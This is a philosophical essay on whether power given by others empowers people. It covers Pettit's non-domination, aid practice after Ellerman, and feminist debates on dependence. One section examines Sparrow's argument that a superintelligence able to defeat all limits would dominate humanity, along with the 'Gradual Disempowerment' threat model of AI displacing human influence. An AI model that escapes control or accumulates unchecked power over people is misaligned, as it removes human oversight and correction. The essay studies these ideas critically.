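Some parents also didn't want to run a school. One said they liked to feel comfortable with it but didn't need to control it. The researchers attributed such remarks to habits parents had learned from other schools, though a busy parent might say the same after thinking it over. Sudbury Valley School's *The Two Realities of Empowerment* gives some support to this second explanation. Everyone at Sudbury Valley, from the four-year-olds to the oldest member of staff, has an equal vote in the meeting that governs the school, and the school regards this as inviolable. Yet the essay begins with a complaint its writer had often heard since 1968, that people who really cared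 about an activity would turn up to defend it. This is the school's own account, but it suggests that people can stay away from meetings for reasons other than having been given power half-heartedly.

A partial grant of power can also grow. The British Parliament gave the vote to some women over thirty in 1918, and ten years later it gave women the vote on the same terms as men. One difference from New Haven is that British politicians needed the support of the women who could already vote, whereas everyone knew the teachers could run their school without the council's approval.

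### The kindly master

Some New Haven parents admitted that they hesitated to raise problems on the council for fear of antagonising their child's teacher. They hesitated even though they had an equal vote and the teachers might have been entirely fair-minded. The philosopher Philip Pettit has built a theory of freedom around situations like theirs.

Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. If freedom means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is free for as long as the kindness lasts. Pettit thinks that is absurd, because the slave acts only with his master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time. Pettit instead defines freedom as *non-domination*, meaning that people are free only if they are not subject to anyone's unchecked power, even a kind person's.

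Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, define republican freedom more exactly. A person is free to do something or not to do it to the extent that nobody else has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in her choice. Interference includes stopping her, penalising her, threatening her and deceiving her about her options. The definition concerns what others can do, so it doesn't matter whether anyone has interfered or plans to.

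"Uncontrolled" also matters, because Pettit doesn't think all interference takes away freedom. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, retells one of Pettit's examples. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. When she refuses to hand it over at once, she frustrates him but doesn't dominate him, because he set the terms and can enforce them. If she keeps the key because she has decided that drinking is bad for him, she does dominate him, however good her motives are.

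The check on a powerful person has to come from outside that person. Pettit says it isn't enough for a master to come to believe that interfering with his slave is wrong, because people act against their beliefs out of weakness or malice. By the same reasoning, a housing official's sincere belief in tenant democracy isn't enough either.

Someone in the slave's position has good reason to keep the master in a good mood, and much of the case for non-domination rests on this. Lovett and Pettit point to marriage in nineteenth-century Britain and America, when law and custom gave husbands wide discretion over their wives. A kind man's wife was better off than a cruel man's, but she too could exercise her freedoms only while her husband remained well disposed. Their rough measure of sufficient protection is the *eyeball test*, which people pass when they can look each other in the eye without fear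 or deference that comes from the other's power to interfere. The New Haven parents failed this test even though they had equal votes.

A gift that someone can withdraw may give him a hold over people that he didn't have when they had nothing to lose. Once the tenants value their seat, the official can keep them quiet about rents by mentioning that he is reviewing how the board works. The hint works better the more they depend on him, and tenants who could get repairs done just as well by going to the newspapers can ignore it. This argument doesn't show that revocable power is no power at all, since the tenants' representative does get lifts repaired, or that the tenants were better off when they had no say.

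It is also unclear whether a benefactor who simply stops giving interferes with anyone. A stranger who sends a poor family money every month, and one day stops, hasn't blocked or punished any of their choices. If he tells them that next month's money depends on how they vote, he has attached a penalty to voting against his wishes, and Pettit would count that as interference. So the argument is strongest against gifts that people have come to rely on and to which the giver can attach conditions, which include much of the help that agencies and officials give.

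### Whether "could" matters if it never happens

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, political philosophers who defend the older idea of freedom as non-interference, think Pettit has mistaken a question about probability for one about power. In Simpson's summary of this criticism, an account of non-interference that considers the probability of interference over time can explain everything valuable in the republican view, including the assurance it offers. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could crush everyone in the district but lives as a recluse. Kramer accepts that the giant dominates his neighbours but denies that this makes them any less free. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) make a similar argument against a related theory. They argue that if the mere possibility of a constraint makes people unfree, then unfreedom is everywhere and the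 theory's ideal of freedom is impossible.

The probability of interference explains more of the slave's trouble than one might expect. If the official has a 5 per cent chance each year of abolishing the tenants' seat, the seat has about a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.95 to the power of ten). Kind officials also retire, and the tenants don't choose the next one. So even someone who cares only about the probability of interference has good reason to distrust a gift that depends on one man's goodwill.

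Lovett and Pettit deny that they neglect probability. They want people to be safe whatever the powerful person happens to want, and in each of those scenarios they want interference to be as unlikely as possible. The disagreement is easier to see with the chance of losing the seat broken into two parts:

chance of losing the seat = chance that the official wants to abolish it × chance that he succeeds if he tries

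Suppose a kind official has a 2 per cent chance of wanting to abolish the seat, and nothing would stop him. The tenants' risk of losing it is 0.02 × 1, or 2 per cent. If a hostile official has a 40 per cent chance of wanting to abolish it, but the city charter would stop him 95 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.4 × 0.05, which is also 2 per cent. If only the total risk matters, the tenants are equally free under both officials. On Pettit's view they are freer under the hostile one, because their safety depends much less on what he wants.

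There is some truth in this, since the tenants of the kind official have every reason to laugh at his jokes. But Carter and Kramer's side has a good answer. If the tenants would probably lose the seat by being rude to him, they are unlikely to be able to both keep the seat and be rude, and an account based on probability can count that as a loss of freedom. For most real benefactors, the two theories will probably lead to similar advice. They differ when nothing anybody does could shake the benefactor's kindness. Pettit still sees a loss of freedom in that case, while Carter and Kramer don't. Simpson reports a third diagnosis, which Niko Kolodny has worked out at length. On this view, a slave who knows for certain that his master will leave him alone has no need to grovel, but he is still a subordinate, and the relationship is wrong because of his inferior standing, not because he lacks freedom.

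### Everyone lives among people who could gang up

Simpson's own objection is that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere together, though none could alone. If one master wants to interfere and the other two refuse, the slave is safe only as long as both keep refusing. If all three are kindly, two would have to change their minds instead of one, but Simpson thinks the slave is still at their mercy and still has reason to keep on good terms with them.

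He sets the example in an Indian village, where a strong young Dalit, from the bottom of the caste order, draws water from a well that upper-caste people also use. Within living memory, mobs lynched Dalits for this. The man carries a knife and could fight off one attacker, but not several. Suppose everyone in the village has sincerely given up caste. The man is now perfectly safe, and only his neighbours' beliefs have changed. But Pettit has already said that a master's beliefs aren't enough to make a slave free, so it is hard to see how he can say that the villagers' beliefs are enough here.

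The law might protect the young man, but then something has to stop the state from dominating him. Pettit thinks the people can do this, because they are disposed to resist a bad government by voting, protesting and, in the last resort, revolution. They hold this power only together, as bathers on a beach can form a chain and rescue a swimmer whom none of them could reach alone. Simpson argues that this creates a dilemma for Pettit, because citizens who can jointly bring down a government can also jointly crush any one of their neighbours. If powers that people hold only together count as real, everyone is at the mercy of their fellow citizens, and if they don't count, nobody controls the state. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with living under other people's power, and that it depends on civic virtue, meaning that enough people restrain themselves because they think they should.

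Lovett and Pettit reply that the argument fails, and they trace it to the idea that the people control the state only as a *potential* team. A team here is a set of people who act together for a limited purpose without forming an organisation, like shoppers in a boycott. Citizens who campaign, vote and go to court already act as a team, and that is how they control the government. They would have to form another kind of team only if the government threw off democratic control and they needed to resist it. Simpson's argument requires that people who might someday join forces count as having power now, and he then extends the worry to any group that might gang up on someone. Lovett and Pettit also say that total protection is impossible and that nobody should demand it, since people need only enough protection to pass the eyeball test.

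This standard gives sensible results. A woman walking through a peaceful town doesn't defer to the strangers around her, though twenty of them could overpower her, but a Dalit man in a village where a lynching recently took place does. The difference seems to depend on how hard it would be for a mob to form and how likely one is, which restores much of Carter and Kramer's position. Simpson is probably right that no institution can free people from relying on each other's restraint, but that doesn't make all such reliance equally bad. Tenants who could lose their seat only if thousands of voters amended the charter still depend on other people, but they don't have to flatter any one person.

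### A friendly AI as master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, have concluded that we need to make sure it is friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would not be enough, because a friendly superintelligence would still have power over us, as a kind owner does over a pet.

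His argument depends on an assumption he takes from the people he criticises, that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If so, only its goodwill would keep it from interfering in people's choices, and humanity would be in the position of the kindly master's slave. People would have a strong incentive to please it, much as dogs try to please their owners.

Sparrow considers whether the AI might simply ask people what they want and then do it, as civil servants carry out a parliament's decisions. He sees some merit in this, since an AI can help people reach their own goals. But he thinks citizens must also be able to stop a government that fails to persuade them, ultimately by overthrowing it, and that nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

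A harder case for him is an AI that is guaranteed never to want to act against people. He admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits. Still, he says, if it wanted to harm people, it could, so they would remain subject to its whims. Human freedom would require an AI that *could not* act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it to want to. He doubts that such a machine would be an agent, or that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake it had made about people's interests. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real risk, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

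Kramer's gentle giant example has more force when applied to an AI than to a human master. A kind master's affection can fade, but an AI might be designed so that it could never come to want to interfere. Its restraint would then be a fixed limit that didn't depend on its mood. Sparrow partly accepts this in his account of what would preserve freedom. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such an AI could be built. If designers could offer only a high probability that the AI would stay friendly, people would again be relying on luck, and they could not undo a bad result.

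The Australian philosopher Morgan Luck has defended the friendly superintelligence. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, he argues that if it would be bad for such an AI to dominate people, this would not be because they had less freedom, provided that the AI tried to give them as much freedom as possible while keeping its ability to interfere for good reasons. On Pettit's definition this doesn't answer Sparrow, because the AI would decide which reasons were good. But it does raise a comparison, which Sparrow passes over, with the employers, landlords and governments that can already interfere with most people and face only weak checks. An AI that restrained all of these might leave someone with one master instead of several. That could greatly improve her daily life, but if that master turned against her, she would have nobody to appeal to.

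The assistants that people use now don't fit this description, because they can't defeat attempts to limit them in the way Sparrow assumes. Their users' benefactor is the company that runs the model, which can raise the price, change how the assistant behaves or close an account. Some companies have already cut off users who relied on them.

### Institutions that stop needing people

So far the benefactor has been someone who could take power back. People can also lose power when nobody decides to take it, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may cause this on the largest scale. In its account, humanity could lose control of the economy, the culture and the state without a superintelligence rebelling, even if each AI system did what its owner asked.

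Kulveit and colleagues think systems such as the economy and the state serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. Consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

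Their closest historical comparison is the *rentier state*, a government funded mainly by a source such as oil revenue. It doesn't depend much on taxing its citizens, so it can ignore them while it buys the loyalty of the army and the rich. A state funded by taxes on AI companies, with machines as its police and soldiers, could ignore its citizens even more thoroughly.

This reverses the roles in the housing example, making the tenants the givers. When the official needs something from them, such as rent or cooperation with inspections, they have some power over him because they can withhold it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that ordinary people have always had this kind of power over the institutions above them, and that AI could remove it by offering a substitute for everything they might withhold.

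Kulveit and colleagues describe a *relative disempowerment* in which the economy booms and people live well on investments or a guaranteed income, but have less and less influence over where society is going. They point out that using a guaranteed income as a remedy makes citizens dependent on the state just when the state has stopped depending on them, so the government gains economic leverage over the people instead of the other way round. The income would be conferred power, lasting only as long as those in charge kept paying it.

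The argument also helps explain why some partial gifts grow and others shrink. The New Haven parents knew that the school would carry on without the council. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues say that mass education and the rule of law under authoritarian governments helped bring democracy to South Korea and Taiwan after two generations. Those governments had to give their people some capacities to have a productive economy, and they could not easily take those capacities back without losing that economy.

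But need can't fully explain why people keep their rights. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work and draw large sums from the state, yet politicians are famously afraid of them. Norway has had enormous oil revenues for decades and remains one of the most democratic countries. A defender of the paper could reply that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that well-established rights can outlast the need that helped to create them. How long those rights would last if almost nobody were needed is unknown because, as the paper itself notes, no such society has ever existed.

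The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI improving until it can do nearly everything people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, for assuming that progress continues without interruption. That is a fair criticism of the timetable. A long interruption would give people more time to secure their position, but it would not settle what happens if AI eventually replaces them completely.

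### What might stop a giver from taking it back

The simplest protection is a law. Since 1999, for instance, water companies in England and Wales have not been allowed to cut off a household over an unpaid bill, so families there don't need to stay on good terms with them. A legislature could put similar duties on AI companies, such as giving long notice before they withdraw a service. The New Haven case suggests that the wording would matter. Although the council's bylaws let it decide almost anything, the teachers needed its agreement for very little. A law that requires a company to get its users' agreement would be harder to get around than one that only requires it to consult them, which would probably leave them with as little power as the council had.

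Laws depend on the people who enforce them. At present courts and police can make a company obey, so legal protection is reasonably strong against the companies that provide today's AI assistants. It would do nothing against the superintelligence that Sparrow describes. Kulveit and colleagues worry about an intermediate case, in which AI systems increasingly draft, interpret and enforce the laws, and people can no longer understand the rules that are supposed to protect them.

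A benefactor can also tie his own hands, as the official would by asking the city to put the tenants' seat in its charter. A promise does much less, because he can break it. A limit in the design of an AI seems at first to be better than either. Simpson remarks in passing that machines might one day protect people without anyone's will being involved, which other people can never do. But somebody writes the software, and as long as the company can update it, the company can delete the limit. If nobody can update it, nobody can correct it either, and Sparrow's worry about fixed mistakes returns. (Researchers have also studied an AI's commitments formally, in mathematical models of human power.)

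Rival providers also protect people by making withdrawal matter less. If three companies offer equally good assistants and switching is easy, a user loses only an afternoon when one of them cuts her off. Suppose each company has a 5 per cent chance of refusing her in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.05 cubed, or one in 8,000. If they all follow the same government order or rent computers from the same supplier, that chance could be close to 5 per cent. She is then much like the slave with three masters, who is safe from any one of them but not if all three act together.

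Competition between suppliers frees a customer from depending on any one of them, but it does not prevent gradual disempowerment and may speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, which gives every supplier a reason to do without people. They expect countries to face the same pressure from one another.

Ownership is the most complete protection against a benefactor's change of mind. Someone who runs an AI model on her own computer doesn't need a company's permission to use it tomorrow, though she still needs electricity and eventually new hardware. But if her business can survive only with the most capable model, and only a company can afford to run that model, owning a weaker one won't make her independent. Owning a superintelligence wouldn't give her control over it either, if Sparrow is right about what it could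 do. And Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence over an automated economy even if they owned a good deal of capital in it.

Owning a model doesn't make her any less dependent on it, even if it is an ordinary model that does all she needs. Nobody can take it away from her with a memo, but if she has run her accounts through it for five years and never learned to do them herself, she will be stuck when it breaks.

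## The view that outsiders can empower if they help in the right way

People who think outsiders can empower others usually have in mind help that leaves someone able to manage without the helper. For example, someone who has never learned to do her own accounts could hire a teacher instead of leaving them to software. She may never learn without this outsider, but once she has learned, she can do the accounts herself after he leaves. People who hold this view accept that much help goes wrong, but they blame how helpers give it.

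The Montgomery bus boycott is good evidence for this view. In the summer of 1955 Rosa Parks, a seamstress and civil rights activist in Montgomery, Alabama, attended a workshop on desegregation at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee, which the white educator Myles Horton had co-founded. That December she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and the city's Black residents stayed off the buses for over a year. Supporters across the country sent money for the car pools that took people to work. Lawyers challenged bus segregation in federal court and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling. The boycotters had help from teachers, donors, lawyers and the courts, yet few would deny that they gained power of their own.

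Few people have ever gained power without help of this sort, so if an outside cause disqualified the result, almost nobody would count as empowered and the word would be useless. Freire's idea of liberation as a mutual process already allows outsiders a role. But the argument from history doesn't show which kinds of help empower people. David Ellerman, an economist and philosopher who spent ten years at the World Bank, has tried to work that out.

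### Overriding and undercutting

The World Bank and Oxfam have described their purpose as helping people to help themselves. Ellerman (2004), in *Helping People Help Themselves*, argues that this goal is puzzling because a helper wants people to act for their own reasons, but anything she offers to motivate them, such as money or praise, is a reason that comes from her. Ellerman quotes the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who asked how a teacher can influence a student not to let outside influences determine what he does.

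Ellerman answers that an outsider can influence people without controlling them. In a later paper, *External Assistance to Autonomy* (Ellerman, 2025), he borrows an example from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics. A father has ten minutes to teach his child the meanings of English words. He can explain a few words, or he can show her how to use a dictionary. The dictionary lesson teaches her no new words, but the number she can learn no longer depends on how much time her father has. He has influenced her, but she still has to look up every word herself.

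Ellerman calls the people who give help *helpers* and the people they help *doers*. Helpers *override* the doers when they impose their own will, usually by attaching rewards and penalties to a plan. He compares them to people in a helicopter above a maze who think they can see the way out and push those below along it. Helpers *undercut* the doers when, out of kindness, they do what the doers would have done for themselves, which gives the doers a reason to stay in need. Mill, though wary of freeing other nations, approved of help for individuals as long as it didn't replace their own work, skill and prudence.

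A helper can easily correct one fault by committing the other. For example, an official who is ashamed of ordering people about may start giving them things instead. Ellerman also thinks that helpers who override people see them as headstrong, while helpers who undercut people see them as helpless.

His chapter in *Capacity for development* (Fukuda-Parr, Lopes and Malik, 2002), a United Nations collection, turns this into five rules:

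- Don't override people's capacity to help themselves by paying them to follow your plan.
- Don't undercut that capacity with open-ended charity.
- Do start from where people are, including the flawed institutions they already have.
- Do see the world through their eyes.
- Do respect their autonomy, which sums up the other four.

He exempts short-term relief after disasters, provided that it really is short.

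### Whether to build the well

Suppose an aid agency offers to drill a well for a village in a dry district if the villagers agree to set up a water committee and collect monthly fees. They agree because they want the water. Ellerman would expect the committee to stop meeting soon after the drillers leave. He compares such reforms to icebergs. The visible part is a rule that anyone can adopt quickly, and the much larger hidden part is the change in habits that makes the rule work. He does allow exceptions. If a government abolishes a tax only because a lender insisted, taxpayers will still gladly stop paying it.

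Now suppose the agency drops its conditions and gives a free well to whichever village has the worst water. The agency no longer tells the villagers what to do, but a neighbouring village that was saving for its own well now has a reason to stop, because a village with a finished well won't get a free one.

Ellerman prefers a third approach. In one village, people have already dug six metres by hand and hit rock. The agency pays for a drill, and the villagers finish the job. The project was already "afoot", as he puts it, so the money helped people do what they wanted to do anyway. To find out whether a project is of this kind, an agency can ask the villagers to pay a substantial share of the cost or all of the first stage. He takes both ideas from insurance, where companies make customers bear part of each loss so they still have a reason to be careful.

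This works less well once villages know about it. Suppose 20 villages would have dug a well anyway, and another 40 start digging to get a grant. An inspector who approves 90 per cent of the first group and half of the second will fund 18 villages from the first and 20 from the second. Ellerman foresees this problem. He adds that inspectors have a motive to let themselves be fooled, since lenders and donors press their staff to "move the money". He wants strict time limits on aid that fills a gap in a project's budget.

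The agency may not have wasted its money on those 20 villages, since their people dug too and now have clean water. Ellerman thinks that reforms people carry out only to get aid don't last, which here would mean that nobody mends the pump. His evidence for this prediction is fairly thin. Much of it is his own experience and the generally disappointing record of aid. He also quotes a 1952 memo by Robert Marjolin, a French architect of the Marshall Plan, who thought that constantly available American money was weakening European governments' will to put their finances in order. The aid ended soon afterwards and Western Europe prospered, which fits Ellerman's advice about time limits but also suggests that several years of very large gifts did no lasting harm.

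Some governments run *social funds*, which pay for small local projects such as schools and wells. Evaluators often compare communities that received this money with similar ones that received none. Ellerman rightly says they should compare them with communities where someone spent the same amount in the best alternative way. His own approach should face the same test, but he offers no such comparison. He cites 18 cases from the book *Reasons for Hope*, but a collection of encouraging cases can't show how often the method fails.

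He also writes as if "the doers" all wanted the same thing. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement*, cite research on an Indonesian tradition of communal work in which people who didn't contribute risked being shunned as unpatriotic. When a village raises its share of the cost of a well, somebody there clearly wants the well, but that person may be the headman, while a widow gives up two days' wages to dig because she is afraid not to.

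The villages that manage to start a well are also unlikely to be the poorest. If the agency helps only them, others will go on drinking from the river. Ellerman's exemption for emergencies doesn't cover a village that has had bad water for generations. There, a free well that breaks after five years would still give people five years with less disease, and the agency may reasonably decide that this matters more than the risk of undercutting anyone's effort.

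### Organisers, rescuers and allies

People who have already started working on a problem know what they want, but others put up with something terrible because they can't imagine it changing. Gram and colleagues describe an ethnography of a South Indian fishing village where women often spoke of their husbands' violence as a force of nature. An agency that waited for these women to organize against the violence themselves might wait a very long time.

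Batliwala, whose work draws on a study of grassroots programmes in South Asia, thinks outsiders should interrupt this kind of resignation. According to a summary in an Institute of Development Studies bibliography (2006), she holds that empowerment starts within women, who must first become aware of the ideology that justifies male domination, but that new ideas and information will come from external agents. These claims seem to conflict, since women would apparently need the new ideas before they could become aware. She could reply that an organiser can tell a woman that people elsewhere punish wife-beating, but only the woman can conclude that her husband has no right to hit her.

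Batliwala's 1993 definition of empowerment, which she recalls in an essay for openDemocracy, required changes in who controls resources and in institutions such as the family, the market and the state, as well as in how women think. An organiser can't give women all of these changes, and a woman can't win them just by thinking differently about herself, so Batliwala looks to an organised mass movement. GSDRC, a research service for development agencies, reports growing evidence that women's rights organisations play a significant part in organising such action. Their members are often hard to classify as insiders or outsiders, since a lawyer from the city may share a villager's sex and language but not her poverty.

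Organisers can also raise subjects that the people they work with would leave out. Batliwala points out, again in openDemocracy, that Freire ignored the subordination of women. A literacy coordinator who kept to the concerns of a group of male labourers might never have heard about it either. But an organiser who raises a subject nobody mentioned is no longer simply starting from where people are, so Batliwala's advice can conflict with Ellerman's.

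In *Empowerment and disempowerment in community development practice*, Anne Toomey (2009) describes eight roles that outsiders play in community development. She calls the first four in this table traditional and the last four alternative.

| Role | What the worker does | Effects that Toomey emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuer | Brings food and medicine in a crisis | Imported food can drive local farmers out of business, so the next famine is worse |
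| Provider | Gives people schools, wells and other goods | People may decide their own efforts are inadequate and wait for donors |
| Modernizer | Introduces new technology and markets | Small farmers may lose income or land |
| Liberator | Teaches people to recognise and fight oppression | New leaders may dismiss people's beliefs and make them dependent again |
| Catalyst | Sparks an idea and lets others pursue it | People get better at solving their own problems |
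| Facilitator | Brings people together and helps them organise | Those whom leaders usually leave out can take part |
| Ally | Supports people as a friend and equal | Trust and mutual support replace charity |
| Advocate | Campaigns, publicises abuses or goes to court | Local problems get attention from more powerful people |

Toomey thinks the traditional roles can disempower people, though she doesn't reject them outright. She thinks rescuers are necessary when people physically can't help themselves, and she credits liberators with empowering a great many people in Latin America. Her example of harm is a government welfare programme in Botswana known as *atlhama-o-je*, "open your mouth and eat", which researchers said encouraged passivity. She contrasts it with the Sarvodaya movement in Sri Lanka, whose workers go to a village when invited and listen instead of bringing a plan.

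Her comparison is lopsided because she describes how the traditional roles fail and how the alternative ones succeed. The alternative roles can surely fail too. She says an advocate need never have met the people he campaigns for, so he may get a factory closed when the workers only wanted masks. The traditional roles can also do more good than their critics expect. The Institute of Development Studies bibliography also summarises research by Janet Townsend and her colleagues in Ghana, India and Mexico. They found that women's groups that organisations set up purely to raise incomes still gave women a place to meet away from men and decide on their own priorities. The organisations were acting as providers, but the women got much of what a facilitator hopes to achieve.

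### Follett on power that has to grow

Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on politics and management, argued in the 1920s that genuine power is a capacity and that nobody can delegate a capacity. A factory manager can put a foreman in charge of the shop but can't give him the ability to run it well, only opportunities to develop it. Follett also contrasted "power-over" with "power-with" decades before Rowlands did. *Understanding empowerment and resolving its paradox* (Eylon, 1998) brought her ideas back into the debate about what managers mean by empowering employees.

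Follett's distinction applies to the New Haven school council, whose parents had authority over the budget but couldn't draft one. On her view, the teachers could have spent a few evenings drafting it with them, which might have helped the parents more than another clause in the bylaws.

Authority still matters. A foreman may know exactly why a machine keeps breaking but be unable to prevent it because nobody will let him stop the line. People also acquire much of their capacity by using authority before they are quite ready for it. Parents who really had to decide how to spend the school's money would have had a strong reason to learn how budgets work. Follett's own advice to give people opportunities seems to require conferring some power at the start.

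### Whether an empowered person can rely on others

Ellerman wants people to become independent of outside help. Some feminists think this is the wrong ambition, and others defend it. Gram and colleagues describe the disagreement as one between *direct freedom*, in which a person must be directly involved in achieving her own goals, and *indirect freedom*, in which other people may achieve them for her.

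They illustrate how hard the choice can be with the example of a newly married couple in Nepal who want a child. The wife would like to finish university and get a job, but she worries about having enough time for the child. Her husband suggests that she give up her studies and stay home. One observer could call this disempowering, because she would depend on him for her future comfort. Another could call it empowering, because he would relieve her of an exhausting double burden in a place where childcare is scarce.

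Defenders of direct freedom, such as the economist Vegard Iversen, argue that a wife in this position gets no practice in making decisions and has to keep her husband happy. Amartya Sen replies that nobody in an interdependent society can be fully self-reliant, so any realistic idea of freedom must include what others do for us. The economist Naila Kabeer found that women in urban Bangladesh did not find leaving violent husbands empowering, because they felt isolated and vulnerable to attack by other men in public. Feminist psychologists also disagree with each other. Stephanie Riger complained that theories of empowerment put mastery and control above co-operation, while Celia Kitzinger thought praising connection as a feminine virtue repeated an old excuse for keeping women out of politics.

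Gram and colleagues conclude that women's empowerment is an *essentially contested concept*, meaning that reasonable people who agree on the facts will still dispute it because their values differ. These differences affect how researchers measure it. Surveys commonly ask who has the final say over household purchases, and a woman who decides jointly with her husband usually counts as empowered, even if he does all the shopping. If researchers instead asked who makes the purchases and counted only women who do so alone, the same woman would count as disempowered. Averaging the two answers would make her "half-empowered", a description that neither side would accept. Gram and colleagues recommend choosing one measure openly and using the others to check how much the result depends on that choice.

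Some of this dispute seems to come from confusing how much a person depends on others with the terms on which she depends on them. Disabled activists have made this distinction since the independent living movement began in the United States around 1970. They define independence as control over one's life, whoever does the physical work. The movement's supporters often say that someone who gets dressed in fifteen minutes with an assistant and then goes to work is more independent than someone who takes two hours to dress alone and is then too tired to go out.

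In Britain, a 1996 law allowed councils to give disabled people money to employ their own assistants. A disabled woman who employs an assistant still depends heavily on him, just as she would depend on the staff in an institution. But the staff would decide when she got up, whereas she can tell her assistant what to do and replace him if he is rude. She therefore no longer needs to keep any one helper in a good mood.

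The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, who has a severely disabled daughter, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that dependence is a normal part of human life. Everyone begins as a helpless infant, and most people who live long enough need care again. Jennifer Nedelsky, a legal theorist, similarly holds that people become autonomous through relationships with parents, teachers and others, not through isolation. If they are right, a good helper can try to make sure that people are able to choose their helpers, direct them, and leave them without being ruined, and doesn't have to aim to end the need for help.

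This makes the Nepali case easier but doesn't settle it. The wife's position would be much safer if she owned half the house and could return to university later. Her own view also matters. Gram and colleagues cite the psychologist Valery Chirkov and his colleagues, who argue that autonomous people choose to depend on those they find supportive and to be independent of those they find coercive. But a person's approval can't be the only test. Gram and colleagues point out that a theory based only on wishes would imply that a woman was empowered when others forced genital mutilation on her, if she believed women should be forced to undergo it.

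Help given on good terms can also be withdrawn altogether. In 2015 the British government closed the Independent Living Fund, which had paid for care for thousands of severely disabled people, and left local councils to take over. Being able to dismiss an assistant gave people no control over what ministers did with the money.

### Whom the helper answers to

A tactful facilitator may never tell a village what to do, but she has usually chosen the village. Her organisation has decided how long she will stay and what results it hopes for. If it pays for wells and not for roads, people who mainly want a road will ask for a well. Nobody has openly overruled them, but the offer has shaped what they say they want.

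Ellerman concedes part of this in a footnote to his United Nations chapter. He notes that people might be strongly motivated to raid their neighbours, so helpers have to judge for themselves whether a project deserves support. He is right about raids, but if helpers may refuse to support a raid, someone has to decide whether they may also refuse to help a village that wants to keep girls out of its new school. Respect for autonomy isn't enough to determine which projects helpers may refuse.

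Employers also constrain helpers. Toomey admits that even a worker who knows all about empowerment can't completely avoid a disempowering role if that is what he is "sent and paid to perform". Ellerman thinks the problem is worse at the World Bank, because its member countries are also its clients. Unlike a commercial bank, it can't stop lending to a bad borrower, so it tries to reduce its risk by controlling its members more closely. More generally, he observes that successful helpers would no longer be needed, which gives organisations a reason to keep finding new needs.

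The American sociologist Nina Eliasoph observed a related problem while researching *Making Volunteers* (2011), for which she spent several years in youth programmes in a Midwestern city she calls Snowy Prairie. She calls such programmes "empowerment projects", and the organisers ran them on short-term grants from several funders at once. The organisers told teenagers that young people would choose and run the activities, but the organisers also had to show funders results by a fixed date. Teenagers learning to run a meeting take a long time to decide anything, so the adults often did the planning and favoured quick activities that wouldn't start an argument.

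The funding also affected how the teenagers talked about themselves. Organisers had to explain to funders that the programmes prevented crime and drug use among young people at risk, and some participants heard this and learned to describe themselves in the same way. Adult volunteers hoped to bond closely with children they barely knew, but they came for only an hour or two a week and left after a few months. Eliasoph studied one city and didn't compare these teenagers with others who had no programme, so she can't say whether they ended up less capable. She does show that organisers who sincerely wanted young people to take charge could take over themselves to meet a reporting deadline.

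Her findings make Ellerman's advice about time limits harder to follow. He worries that helpers will stay too long, but the helpers in Snowy Prairie often left too soon. It would be better to base the leaving date on what people can do for themselves, but someone would still have to judge that. An organisation that needs to justify its budget may decide that they aren't ready, and a funder with a new priority may decide that they are. The people receiving the help know more about their own situation than either, though they may not want to give up free help.

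Agencies could at least let people hire their own help, as disabled people in Britain do with their assistants. A village with its own budget could employ an engineer for a month and dismiss him early if he didn't do the work the villagers wanted. The agency would still have decided which village got the budget. It might also have less influence than it thinks. Cornwall and Edwards observe, in their introduction to a collection on women's empowerment, that much of the significant change in women's lives happens outside the programmes that development agencies usually run.

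## The case for AI systems that increase people's power

An AI assistant that works alongside someone from second to second can't keep stopping to ask what she wants, so researchers have usually designed assistants to guess her goal from her actions and then help her reach it. Some researchers think the assistant should instead widen the range of things she can bring about herself, without guessing her goal.

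*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem of guessing a person's goal with an example in which a robot controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only B. A robot that tried to increase her options would open both B and C. It would leave A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. Guesses can fail because people act less consistently than the software assumes, or because the person's real goal isn't one the software considers.

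Du and colleagues also worry about assistants that correctly guess what a person wants. Suppose heavy objects block a corridor and a robot knows that someone wants to reach the far end. It could carry her there or move the objects so that she can walk. They think either might be appropriate, depending on context, but they designed their method to clear the path. Ellerman makes much the same distinction between helping people do something and doing it for them.

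### Measuring power in bits

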